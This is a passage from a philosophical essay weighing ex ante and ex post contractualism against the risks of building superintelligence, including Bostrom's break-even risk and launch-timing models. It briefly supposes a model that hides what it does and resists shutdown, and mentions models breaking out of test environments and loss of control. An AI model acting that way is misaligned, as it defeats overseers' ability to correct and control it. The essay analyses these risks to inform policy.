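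This protects the labourer in the minefield and the person in the opaque box, but it also creates a problem for ordinary medicine. When a real vaccine harms one child in a million, the cause is probably something already present in that child's body, so a great many medical programmes would have a hidden victim with an undiscounted complaint. Frick avoids this by treating all probabilities as measures of what we know. But ignorance can then make an act permissible, so he needs some limit on when it can.

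He gives one in a case where doctors could identify the doomed children, but only with a very expensive test. He says the doctors may go ahead without the test, given "justifiable limits on the resources we can be expected to expend". But an authority that skipped a cheap test could not cite each child's good prospects, since those prospects would look good only because it had neglected to test.

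### The lottery that everyone should want

Scanlon rejected the ex ante view for a different reason in 1998. Suppose that each year a country of fifty million people picks ten at random and kills them in medical experiments that save ten thousand others. Each person's annual chance of being picked is one in five million, and their chance of being saved is one in five thousand. Everyone's prospects improve, so on the ex ante view nobody has a complaint. Most of us would think the scheme monstrous, especially when someone who has been picked is begging the doctors to stop.

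Frick answers by looking at that morning. According to Suikkanen, he proposes a "decomposition test" for any plan that involves a series of voluntary actions. The plan is acceptable only if the people carrying it out can justify each action to everyone at the time they take it. Everyone's prospects are good when the lottery starts. But when the surgeon picks up the knife, one identified person faces certain death, and the surgeon cannot justify the operation to her by appealing to her own interests. The whole plan fails the test because this last step does. Vaccine 2 passes because its users never have to knowingly kill a particular child.

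The test also explains a pair of cases from Frances Kamm, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A city may let ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. But many people think it may not order drivers to keep going when they see a pedestrian ahead, even if braking would mean that the five patients in the back die. The expected number of deaths is the same under both policies, but the second requires a driver to run over someone in plain view, and the driver could not justify that to the person in the road.

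This answer requires Frick to give up part of what made his view attractive. The lottery improves everyone's prospects, so the ex ante Pareto principle recommends it, but the decomposition test forbids it. Frick can therefore no longer hold that improving everyone's prospects at the start is enough to justify a risk.

The test may also miss cases it should catch. Suppose an official presses one button in January, and a machine the country has built then picks the ten people, seizes them and performs the experiments. Nobody acts after the button is pressed, so there is no later action to justify. Yet the machine's victims have the same complaint as the surgeon's, and automating the killing doesn't seem to answer it. James treats the lottery differently, in a way that doesn't depend on the number of steps. He considers the size of the risk irrelevant. For him, the central issue is people's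 interest in controlling what happens to their own bodies, and whether that interest can rule out an appeal to the lives saved. The machine violates that interest just as the surgeon does.

### Is this cost-benefit analysis under another name?

Fried raises the same dilemma as James. She says the ex post view "proves too much" and the ex ante view "proves too little". When a million people are in the same position, the policy that gives each of them the best prospects also gives the highest total, so the ex ante contractualist reaches the same answer as the cost-benefit analyst.

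She accepts that the two can diverge when some people face worse odds than others, but says that in practice we rarely know who those people are or can act on that knowledge. In a later chapter, *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, she credits the ex ante view with removing a paradox in Scanlon's original theory, which made the wrongness of an act depend on its consequences. But she objects that the view works only in a small set of artificial cases that philosophers like but people rarely face.

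James defends the ex ante view by distinguishing "good aggregation" from "bad aggregation". The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose whatever produced the highest average well-being. James denies that this settles what we may do to people. On his contractualist view, an official may use a cost-benefit rule when relying on it benefits people generally and no one has a reasonable complaint about the risk it exposes them to. If someone has such a complaint, the official can't answer it by pointing to the total benefit.

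That gives a different justification for many of the same decisions, as Fried had said contractualists might be able to do. She asked whether they would ever decide differently. They sometimes would, as in Frick's examples of the third vaccine and the trapped miner. In the second, the mine's owners can either pay for a rescue or spend the money on cutting the lifetime risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred other miners. The analyst chooses the safety work because it would save two lives on average. The ex ante contractualist chooses the rescue because the trapped miner faces certain death, while the safety work would give any one of his colleagues only a two-percentage-point reduction in risk.

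The view supports the rescue however many colleagues there are. With a thousand of them, the rescue costs about twenty lives, and Frick agrees that this goes too far. He concludes that contractualism must be supplemented with other moral principles, such as concern for a much greater loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory isn't worth much if it needs supplementing whenever it gives a bad answer, and that ex post contractualists could add the same principles. Adding up well-being would not save the person in the opaque box either. Sparing 25 people half a point each is worth 12.5 points in total, against 10 for a life, so the total also favors the shot.

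Fried's criticism is strongest where everyone is in much the same position. People exposed to frontier AI share the danger of extinction but differ in other ways. An 80-year-old with cancer and a healthy child stand to gain and lose very different amounts, and each knows which position they are in. Fried says we usually lack this sort of information, so the ex ante view need not reduce to cost-benefit analysis here, though it will have to deal with people whose interests conflict.

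### What a developer would have to show

None of these philosophers applies the view to AI, but extending it is fairly simple. A developer who defends building AI on the ground that it improves everyone's prospects must show that each person can expect more from it than from every available alternative, not just more than from having no AI.

Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and AI would give her another 20 if it went well. These figures are invented, and they treat a catastrophe as immediate death. If building at full speed carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, she can expect 0.9 × 60, or 54 years, which is 14 more than she would have without AI. But suppose slower development would halve the risk and the delay would take away two of her extra years. She could then expect 0.95 × 58, or about 55 years, so she has a modest complaint against full speed. If slowing down harmed someone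 else more, we would have to compare the two complaints. Whether real people's prospects improve at all depends on numbers that are much harder to estimate.

The worry about unknown victims applies to some AI risks more than others. It doesn't apply to extinction, where either everyone lives or everyone dies, so no one's survival depends on a stranger's death. That makes the ex ante view more plausible for extinction risk than for vaccines.

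Frick's and Steuwer's versions differ on disasters that kill only some people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will use AI to make a virus that kills a million people, all carriers of a gene nobody has yet identified. Averaged over eight billion people, each person's risk of death is 1 in 80,000, and on Frick's version that is the only risk anyone can complain about. On Steuwer's version, a carrier could complain about the full 10%, provided that figure is an objective chance and doesn't also reflect our ignorance.

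Frick's condition about expensive tests applies in both cases. Developers cannot rely on favourable guesses about a system if they could have found out more at a reasonable cost, for instance by testing it properly or letting outsiders test it. When prospects are used to justify a risk, they should be judged on the evidence that the people imposing the risk ought to have had.

### One training run at a time

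Frontier AI development is a series of decisions. A developer trains a model, tests it, uses it internally, releases it, and then starts on a bigger one. Frick's test implies that the developer must be able to justify each step, at the time of taking it, to everyone that step endangers.

This stops developers from using the good parts of a project to justify the bad ones. Suppose one AI system would add ten years to the woman's life at a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a more powerful successor would add two more years at an 8% risk. Together they give her about 47 years, better than the 40 she started with. But once the first system is running safely, she has 50 years ahead of her, and going on to the second would cut that to about 48, so the developer should stop. A careful comparison at the outset would have shown the same, because stopping after the first system was always an option. But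 in practice companies raise money for, and talk about, the whole process of reaching superintelligence, and it is easy to defend the next step by pointing to the cures at the end.

Frick's test matters more when the evidence changes after a developer has committed to a release. Suppose investors will fund a model only if the developer promises to release it whatever the safety tests show. The model will probably be safe and very useful, so everyone's prospects improve when the developer makes the promise. Then the tests show that the model hides what it is doing and resists attempts to shut it down. The promise may have been a good bet for everyone, as the medical lottery was, but the developer still has to justify the release to the people now in danger, and an old promise to investors gives them no reason to accept it. A developer that accepts Frick's test should therefore refuse to make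 such a promise.

Pausing must also pass this test. A patient who would survive if the next model arrived this year can object to a delay, and the strength of her objection may change as treatments improve or her illness gets worse.

Waiting until release to ask for a justification is often too late. A model can put outsiders at risk before anyone has decided to release it, as the breakouts from test environments in the summer of 2026 showed. If a training run or an internal trial carries the danger, the developer must be able to justify that step.

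Passing the test at each step is necessary, but it does not show that the whole plan is acceptable. Twenty releases that each carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe together carry a risk of about 9.5%. A developer who approves each one because its risk is too small to worry about will have imposed close to the 10% risk that alarmed people in the first place.

Frontier AI also has counterparts to the machine that runs the medical lottery. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall them. If people lose control of a superintelligence, there may be no later human decisions. Read literally, Frick's test would then have nothing left to apply to, and a developer could pass more easily by making its project impossible to stop. To avoid that, contractualists should treat giving up the power to stop as a step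 that needs its own justification. At that step, people can object to everything the system might do afterwards and to losing the chance to change course when they learn more.

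## Is building superintelligence a good gamble for each person alive?

Suppose success gave the woman with 40 years left more than a thousand extra years instead of 20. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes that possibility seriously and concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe can be a good gamble for people now alive. Here he adopts a person-affecting view, which judges an act only by how it affects people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, and he leaves future generations for another paper. He doesn't discuss contractualism, but an ex ante contractualist needs an estimate of what each person can expect from superintelligence, and his is the most detailed one available.

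### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares AI development to a dangerous operation offered to a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this to Russian roulette, the comparison often made by people who want to stop AI development. Without the operation, the patient has perhaps a few months to live, and her risk of dying adds up day by day. She might die in surgery, but if she survives she gains many healthy years. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since disease, ageing and accidents kill about 170,000 people a day.

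The two comparisons differ in what the person at risk stands to gain. Someone who survives Russian roulette has gained nothing unless she bet on the result, whereas a surgical patient takes the risk for her own benefit. This difference matters a great deal to contractualists. A developer who endangered people mainly to make money for shareholders would be forcing them to play Russian roulette. If the people exposed would get the cure, the developer could offer them some justification.

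The heart patient should accept a very risky operation because she has only months to live and can't wait for a better surgeon. Most people alive, though, are more like a healthy 35-year-old who will die eventually. If a surgeon offered her an operation that had a 10% chance of killing her but might let her live for centuries, she would probably first ask whether it would be safer in a few years.

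### The break-even risk

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, so life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the probability that the launch kills everyone at once is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. This is true for any x below about 97%, the break-even risk.

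The general formula also allows for life getting better as well as longer. At a constant yearly mortality of m, a person can expect to live 1/m years. Let m₀ and m₁ be the mortality before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Then launching now beats never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. Bostrom also considers people who care less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as this year, so most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing. He considers risk-averse people too, for whom each extra year adds less value than the one before. The last three rows of the table apply his formulas to the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it.

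| If the launch succeeds | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no better than life now | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good | 98.6% |
| 60 years, no better than life now | 33.3% |
| 60 years, each twice as good | 66.7% |
| 1,400 years, no better, discounted at 3% a year | about 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good, discounted at 3% a year | about 72% |
| The same, for someone moderately averse to risk | about 61% |

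Someone "moderately averse" to risk is still quite bold. Bostrom takes the figure from research in health economics, but leaving discounting aside, it describes a person with 40 years left who would accept a coin toss between immediate death and 103 more years of life. I doubt many people would accept it.

All these figures are far above Hubinger's 10%. A 10% risk is worth taking if success would give a person a life at least about 11% better than the one she would otherwise have. For someone with 40 years left, that is less than five extra years. So if the only options were building superintelligence now or never building it, developers could make a strong case to most people without mentioning immortality.

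In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. A commenter had pointed out that Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for a lottery that certainly kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the lottery monstrous. Bostrom answered that actively killing a random part of the population may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the expected death toll is the same, and that the lottery would leave people with extremely unequal lives. Both are good replies, but neither is about life expectancy, so accepting them means accepting that life expectancy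 alone can't settle which risks are justified.

### Better than never is not enough

If developers could launch later and more safely, an ex ante contractualist will expect them to justify launching now to the people who would do better with a delay.

The real choice is when to launch, as Bostrom recognizes, and most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about that. In his main model, 2.5% of people die each year until the launch, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Suppose the risk is 20% today and halves every year. Launching now gives a person an expected 1,120 more years of life, and never launching gives 40. According to the tables in the paper's forum version, the best time to launch is 2.6 years from now. By then the risk would be about 3.4%, and the model's equations give a life expectancy of about 1,270 years for that launch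 date. So launching now is far better than never launching, but people could still complain that it takes about 150 years off their life expectancy compared with waiting.

The best delay is longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. A short wait is enough if the risk falls very fast, and if it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. For a risk that starts at 50%, the best delay in the model is one year if the risk falls by 99% a year, about four years if it halves each year, and more than nine years if it falls by 10% a year. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

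Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it shrinks the reward. With a 3% discount rate, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching at once. But if life after success would also be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want that life sooner. Risk aversion lengthens the wait, though usually not by much. The risk can still be high at launch. For a moderately risk-averse person who starts with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in the model is 8.4 years, and launching then has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

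Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work goes at a steady pace. He expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, and then 5% or less. If such a system existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be about 16 months. If it were five years away and developers could speed up its arrival, they should build it as fast as possible and then pause for the same 16 months, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

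The advice to hurry depends on two assumptions. The first is that safety researchers will learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors. That is plausible, but Bostrom's rates of safety progress are guesses. The second, built into his model, is that a catastrophe can happen only at launch. Yet models have already broken out of test environments, so a developer could lose control of a powerful system before launching it. If studying the system is dangerous, the fast progress that Bostrom expects during the pause carries a risk that his model omits.

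Bostrom's treatment of testing fits contractualism better. He models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it repeatedly as safety work proceeds. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A developer that has promised investors a release date may be unwilling or unable to delay.

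### How long is it worth waiting?

A simple rule can replace the tables if life after success would be worth far more than life before it. A person can then judge the gamble by her chance of living to see success. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if developers launch now, d the amount by which a year's delay would reduce that risk, and m her chance of dying from something else during that year.

1. If developers launch now, her chance of reaching the long life is 1 − p.
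2. If they wait a year, she must first survive the year and then the launch, so her chance is (1 − m) × (1 − p + d).
3. When m and d are small, the second chance is higher if d / (1 − p) > m.

Waiting is therefore better for a person as long as the yearly fall in catastrophe risk, divided by the chance of success, is greater than their yearly risk of dying from other causes. With a 10% risk of catastrophe and Bostrom's mortality figure of 2.5% a year, catastrophe risk must fall by more than about 2.25 percentage points a year (0.9 × 2.5) for waiting to be better.

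Bostrom's appendix gives almost the same answer. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r is the proportional rate at which the risk is falling. Since p × r is the yearly fall in risk, waiting is better while d > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁. With his figures, the risk must fall by at least 2.18 points a year for waiting to be better. The simple rule leaves out m₁, which accounts for the year of ordinary life a person has while waiting. That year is worth 1/1,400 of the life that success would bring.

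The figure for mortality makes a much bigger difference. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Bostrom uses 2.5% because a constant mortality of 1 in 40 a year gives people 40 more years on average. But most people are very unlikely to die this year and much more likely to die when they are old. Bostrom's figure gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies about 205 million deaths a year today. For a delay of a few years, it overstates the danger of waiting more than threefold.

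At actual mortality and a 10% risk, the risk needs to fall by only about 0.7 percentage points a year to justify waiting, from 10% to 9.3% in the first year. If the risk falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula, using his mortality figure, is to launch at once. Correcting that one number changes his conclusions substantially, because the best choice is then to wait nearly five years, until the risk is about 6%.

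Averages still hide large differences between people. Someone who will probably die this year would want a launch much sooner than a healthy child would, and contractualists have to consider both their claims. Impatience also favors an earlier launch. Someone who discounts her own future at 3% a year and expects a vastly better life after success should add those three points to her annual risk of death, so she would agree to wait only if waiting reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 3.4 points a year.

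The delay rule also depends on whose survival we care about. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already weighed the danger of waiting against the danger of launching. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people should accept even more. Under the delay rule, this is because an individual loses more by waiting. Each person faces a substantial risk of dying every year, while humanity as a whole is much less likely to die out from causes other than AI.

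Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A pause without safety work would lead to deaths without reducing the risk, and Bostrom lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire. Still, under the rule, developers who put the risk at 10% and refuse to wait need good reason to think that another year of work, including their own safety team's, would reduce it by less than about 0.7 percentage points.

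### People care about more than their own lifespan

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says that Bostrom's recklessness upsets him. He objects that Bostrom's model leaves out almost everything except how long and how pleasantly people live. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. In his view, it would be paternalistic to insist that these people really want the gamble and are just confused. He also thinks that building superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

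Häggström gives no survey evidence, and a quick reaction to a strange question may not show what people would want after thinking about it. Many people who laugh at the idea of living to 1,000 would still accept a treatment that kept them healthy for another ten years, and then another ten. But he is right that people want things the model leaves out. They want their children to outlive them and the places and traditions they are part of to carry on.

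Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for others on their preferred launch date roughly cancel out. Old people who love their grandchildren may want a later launch than they would choose for themselves, while young people who love their grandparents may want an earlier one. In the forum discussion, he agreed that people also care whether the world ends, but said this belongs in a separate analysis. He sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics, but thinks that part is worth working out on its own.

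An example shows roughly how much the omission matters. Suppose a woman cares about some things that a catastrophe would destroy and success would not improve, such as the survival of her town, and together they matter as much to her as her remaining 40 years. If success would give her 1,400 years, her break-even risk drops only from 97% to 94%. If it would add just 20 years, her break-even risk drops from 33% to 20%. So when the choice is between now and never, Häggström's objection makes little difference to anyone who really wants to live for 1,400 years.

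The woman's concern for her town makes more difference to the timing. If she dies while developers are waiting, she loses her chance of a long life but the town survives, whereas a catastrophe would destroy both. If she cares about the town as much as she cares about living for 1,400 years, a fall in risk of about 0.35 points would be enough to justify another year's wait, instead of 0.7. People who care more about things that will outlast them should therefore be more patient.

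One of Bostrom's sources also gives reason for caution about assuming that life after success would be many times better. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to show that old people value staying alive. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which means they valued a year in excellent health at most about 9% more than a year in their current health. That is far less than the factors of two and ten in his tables, though superintelligence might improve much more than health.

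### Would the extra years arrive?

The model also assumes that if AI doesn't kill everyone, everyone gets the long life. But ageing may be harder to treat than Bostrom expects, the treatments may reach only some people, or whoever controls the AI may use it for other purposes.

This kind of doubt weakens the simple model less than one might expect. Suppose a successful launch has only a 1-in-100 chance of bringing 1,400 years of life, and otherwise people live for the same 40. A survivor could then expect about 54 years, and the break-even risk would still be 25%. But this result depends heavily on the size of the possible benefit. A developer would be asking people to accept a one-in-four chance of death when, even if they survived, they would have a 99% chance of no benefit and a 1% chance of a benefit nobody has ever had. Few people would accept a medical operation on those terms, and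 they could refuse without having miscalculated.

Some outcomes are also worse than death. A commenter on the paper argued that if powerful people aligned superintelligence to themselves, everyone else might live under a domination they could never escape. Bostrom suggests that, given his assumptions, the tolerable probability of AI escaping human control without killing everyone could be as high as 100%. Contractualists should resist that conclusion, because a person can object to how others treat her as well as to how long she lives, and a long life under a permanent master would not answer her objection to how she is treated.

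People might also get many of the benefits without superintelligence if researchers can slow ageing, with or without the help of less powerful AI. Bostrom accepts that this would change the best timing. He says that if we became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off launching superintelligence for 50 years, since most people would live to see it. Another commenter complained that Bostrom works out what such a breakthrough would mean but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late rather than early.

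On a contractualist view, a developer can't count a cure as a benefit of superintelligence if a safer programme would have produced it at about the same time. It can count only the benefits beyond what the safer programme would have provided. The treatment that came too late for Amodei's father, for example, was developed without superintelligence.

### How cautious may people be?

Two people can agree about the odds and about how good each outcome would be, and still disagree about whether to take a gamble. The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that both can be rational, because people may reasonably differ in how much weight they give to the worst outcome. For example, a cautious person might treat a 90% chance of success as if it were 81%, the square of 0.9. If she has 40 years left to live, success would add 20, and failure would kill her, her break-even risk is about 18%, compared with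 33% for someone who takes the odds at face value. At a 25% risk, that other person would want developers to go ahead, but she would not.

In *Contractualism and Risk Preferences* (2021), Tobey Scharding argues that ex ante contractualists have overlooked that some people could reasonably reject a limit on risk that suits bolder people. Scharding proposes using the population's average attitude to risk to set a threshold, and permitting only risks that fall below it.

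It is odd for a contractualist to rely on people's average attitude to risk, since the cautious woman can object that her neighbours' boldness gives her no reason to gamble with her life. But if the most fearful person alive set the limit on acceptable risk, nobody could drive a car. Scanlon's generic reasons offer a standard between the average and the extreme. Reluctance to stake one's life on a gamble should count because we can expect it of people in general, but a refusal to accept a one-in-a-billion risk should not.

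With surgery, we hardly need to settle this, because each patient can accept or decline the operation according to her own tolerance for risk. In the forum discussion, one commenter objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that anyone can study what would be good for her without claiming the right to decide. That is fair as a defence of his paper, but nobody can opt out of superintelligence once a developer launches it.

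Bold and cautious people disagree mostly about whether to launch now or never. If both think life after success would be worth far more than life before it, launching now and launching later are two gambles for the same prize, and losing either means an early death. Both should prefer the gamble with the better chance of winning, however cautious they are. So if another year of safety work would reduce the risk by more than the delay rule requires, bold people have as much reason as cautious people to object to a launch today. If they doubt that the prize is so large, the ordinary years they would have while waiting count for more, and they have even more reason to wait unless they are very impatient.

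## Can those who would be killed object whatever the odds?

Bostrom calculates what each person can expect from superintelligence before anyone knows how it will turn out. If it went wrong, she would lose the rest of her life, and good odds beforehand would not restore any of it. Ex post contractualists therefore want developers to justify what the victims of a catastrophe would suffer, as well as everyone's chance of suffering it. Rüger, among others, thinks contractualists should judge risks this way.

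### The victim nobody can name

The case for the ex post view is clearest when someone is certain to suffer, as when one of the hundred labourers will hit the unexploded mine. Reibetanz Moreau thinks that labourer's complaint should reflect "the full magnitude of the harm or benefit" (quoted in Endörfer), whether or not we know who he is.

Michael Otsuka argues, as Steuwer reports, that a hundred 1% risks in the minefield add up to an injury that one actual labourer will suffer, whereas no football viewer misses the 285 years that all the viewers' losses add up to. This is his answer to the worry that counting the risks together may look like adding up a hundred small complaints, which contractualists say they don't do.

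*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) reaches a similar conclusion from a principle about rational choice. In its main example, two boys, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless they are treated. A stranger, Teresa, can make only one of two medicines and must give the same one to both. If perfect sight is worth 1, the first medicine leaves each boy with a considerable impairment worth 0.8. The second gives one boy perfect sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment worth 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine therefore gives both boys better prospects, with an expected value of 0.825 each instead of 0.8.

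Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the first medicine. They assume that if she knew Bill would be the unlucky one, she would rightly put his sight ahead of a slightly higher total, and would do the same for Adam. She already knows that one of them will be unlucky. Since she would choose the first medicine whichever name she learned, she should choose it now. Their full-information principle says that if you would rank two options the same way whichever state of the world you learned you were in, you should rank them that way already.

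A defender of the gamble could say that a guardian of only one boy would accept it for him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that each guardian would accept only because he didn't know what would happen to his own boy. If Teresa knew Bill would lose, she could hardly justify the second medicine to him by saying his guardian hadn't known. Teresa can't know in advance which boy will lose, but she can work out that two fully informed guardians would disagree.

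Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply the argument to a 2009 decision by a US task force, which recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have prevented some early deaths. They think that public officials responsible for justice in health should not choose a policy solely because it gives each woman slightly better prospects.

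Teresa can still take fairness into account. If it matters that the unlucky boy had an equal chance of perfect sight, she can count his having had that chance as part of his outcome. Fleurbaey's earlier article *Assessing risky social situations* (2010) mentions an old puzzle about this. If tossing a coin for a prize makes the result fairer, it might seem that we should toss again as soon as somebody wins, to make the chances equal again. One answer is that we don't need a second toss because the first already gave everyone a fair chance.

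### Would it ground every aeroplane?

The standard objection to the ex post view is that it forbids far too much. Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a busy flight path and gets no benefit from air travel. A part falls off an aeroplane and hits him, and he loses his left arm. Ten million people are in his position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an accident, so we can expect about ten victims. No traveller's complaint about having to stay on the ground is as strong as Jeb's, so the ex post view seems to forbid flying.

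Endörfer limits the problem by applying the view only to foreseeable harm, where at least one person is almost certain to suffer. He sets the threshold at roughly a 1-in-n risk for each of n people, but that is too low for near-certainty. Steuwer imagines forty million Californians, each facing a gun with an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. The chance that anyone dies is only 63%. For a 99% chance of at least one death, each person's risk would have to be about 4.6 times as high. The risk in Jeb's case is well above even that level, so restricting the view to foreseeable harm doesn't make flying permissible.

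Sune Holm replies that these activities also save lives and prevent other serious burdens, a reply Suikkanen takes up. A ban on flying would also harm people, such as patients who need an air ambulance. Endörfer adds that when people will die under either policy, we can use the number of deaths as a tie-breaker. A city may therefore let ambulances speed if this saves more people than it kills. Developers could use the same reply if AI would save patients who would otherwise die. This reply doesn't justify holiday flights, though, because nobody would die without them.

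Rahul Kumar, who favours the ex ante view, thinks air travel is justifiable to people like Jeb if airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure. Compensation may help ex post contractualists even more, since a fully compensated victim has little left to complain about, but nobody can compensate the dead. Endörfer accepts that the ex post view forbids an activity that will kill people who don't benefit from it and that prevents no comparable harm. He suggests that airlines perhaps shouldn't fly over the homes of people who can't afford to fly.

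Steuwer has an objection that is harder to accept in this way. Suppose a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities treat the water with a chemical that gives each person an independent one-in-forty-million chance of death. If the state decides for everyone, there is a 63% chance that the treatment will kill somebody, which may be enough to outweigh the loss of a finger. If each county decides for itself, the chance of a death in Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 people, is only about 1%. Every county might then be allowed to treat its water even though the state may not, although each resident's risk is the same either way. A developer could exploit this by releasing a risky product in one small region at a time.

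### Living under the risk

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. He keeps each victim's complaint at full strength, as ex post contractualists do, and adds that anyone exposed to a risk can also complain about having had to live under it. He borrows an example from James Lenman in which Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object to the danger Jones put him in. If it does fire, Smith has that complaint as well as the one about his death.

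Contractualists don't add up different people's complaints, but they do let one person combine her own. Suikkanen uses this to approve Vaccine 2, the riskier of Frick's vaccines. Under Vaccine 2, a child who dies can complain about dying and about having faced a 0.1% risk of death. Under the safer vaccine, each child can complain about a paralysed leg and about having faced a 100% risk of one. If we give enough weight to complaints about risk, a child's combined complaint is stronger under the safer vaccine, so the authority should use the riskier one. Suikkanen defends air travel similarly, arguing that a ban would expose people to greater risks than flying does.

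It is hard to decide how much weight is enough. Suikkanen argues that some version of his view will give the right verdicts about such cases, whatever those verdicts are. But an official who doesn't already know whether to permit a risk can't use those verdicts to set the weight. The view also seems to count the paralysed leg twice, since a child who is sure to lose the use of a leg has one complaint about the loss and another about its certainty. Without the second complaint, the comparison is again between death and a paralysed leg.

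Even so, the complaint about living under a risk is worth keeping. Suppose developers take a 10% risk of extinction and nobody dies. On Suikkanen's view, everyone could still object that the developers had risked their lives, just as Smith can when Jones's gun doesn't fire. If only actual harm counted, nobody could complain.

### Eight thousand deaths, or a tiny chance of eight billion

The mine, aeroplane and vaccine examples all involve harm to some people and not others, whereas extinction would kill everyone. Ex post contractualists have written little about AI, so we have to work out what their arguments imply for it.

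Suppose two technologies each give all 8 billion people alive a one-in-a-million chance of death. With the first, the risks are independent. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300. The chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 10³⁴⁷⁴, so in practice somebody will. With the second, the risk is shared. There is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is again 8,000, but 8,000 deaths is not a possible outcome.

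The argument from the certain victim applies only to the first technology, which will kill thousands of people. Not knowing their names doesn't weaken their complaints. The second technology will probably have no victims.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence and assumes that a catastrophe would hit all the competitors equally. It contrasts this with the usual economic case, in which the harm falls entirely on others, as when a factory pollutes a river that only its neighbours use.

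It would be strange if sharing a danger with everyone made it easier to justify imposing. Steuwer shows that ex post contractualists have trouble avoiding this result. In one version of the pathogen case, Bob Johnson will lose a leg unless a gas is released over California. The gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing all forty million Californians, so the expected number of deaths is one, the same as if a giant roulette wheel were certain to kill exactly one Californian.

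Steuwer thinks ex post contractualists should want to discount a possible victim's complaint by the chance that there will be no victim, and to treat policies alike when the expected number of deaths is the same. In this case they can't do both. Once they discount, even the worst-off Californian has a complaint against only a one-in-forty-million chance of death, which is trivial next to a lost leg. They could give the gas the same weight as the wheel by adding up forty million such complaints, but then it would be hard to stop the football viewers from adding up theirs against Jones. Steuwer concludes that they must permit the gas. They would then protect one unknown person from certain death, but accept an equal expected loss of life when either everyone dies or no one does.

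Ex post contractualists might reply that a complaint about a small risk of death differs in kind from a complaint about missing a football match, so we may add up only the risks of death. But ex ante contractualists could say the same about the roulette wheel, which would give them less reason to switch to the ex post view.

### When everyone lives or dies together

Suppose everyone is like the woman with 40 years left, who would gain another 20 if AI succeeds. If the risk of extinction is 10%, each person can expect 54 years with AI instead of 40 without it, so on the ex ante view, building AI is better than having no AI.

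To apply the ex post view, Steuwer suggests thinking about positions instead of named people. The worst-off position belongs to whoever does worst in each outcome, who may be Ann in one outcome and Bob in another. We value that position by weighting what it brings in each outcome by the outcome's probability. Here everyone fares the same within each outcome, so the worst-off person has no years left if the AI kills everyone and 60 years if it succeeds. The worst-off position is therefore also worth 0.9 × 60, or 54 years.

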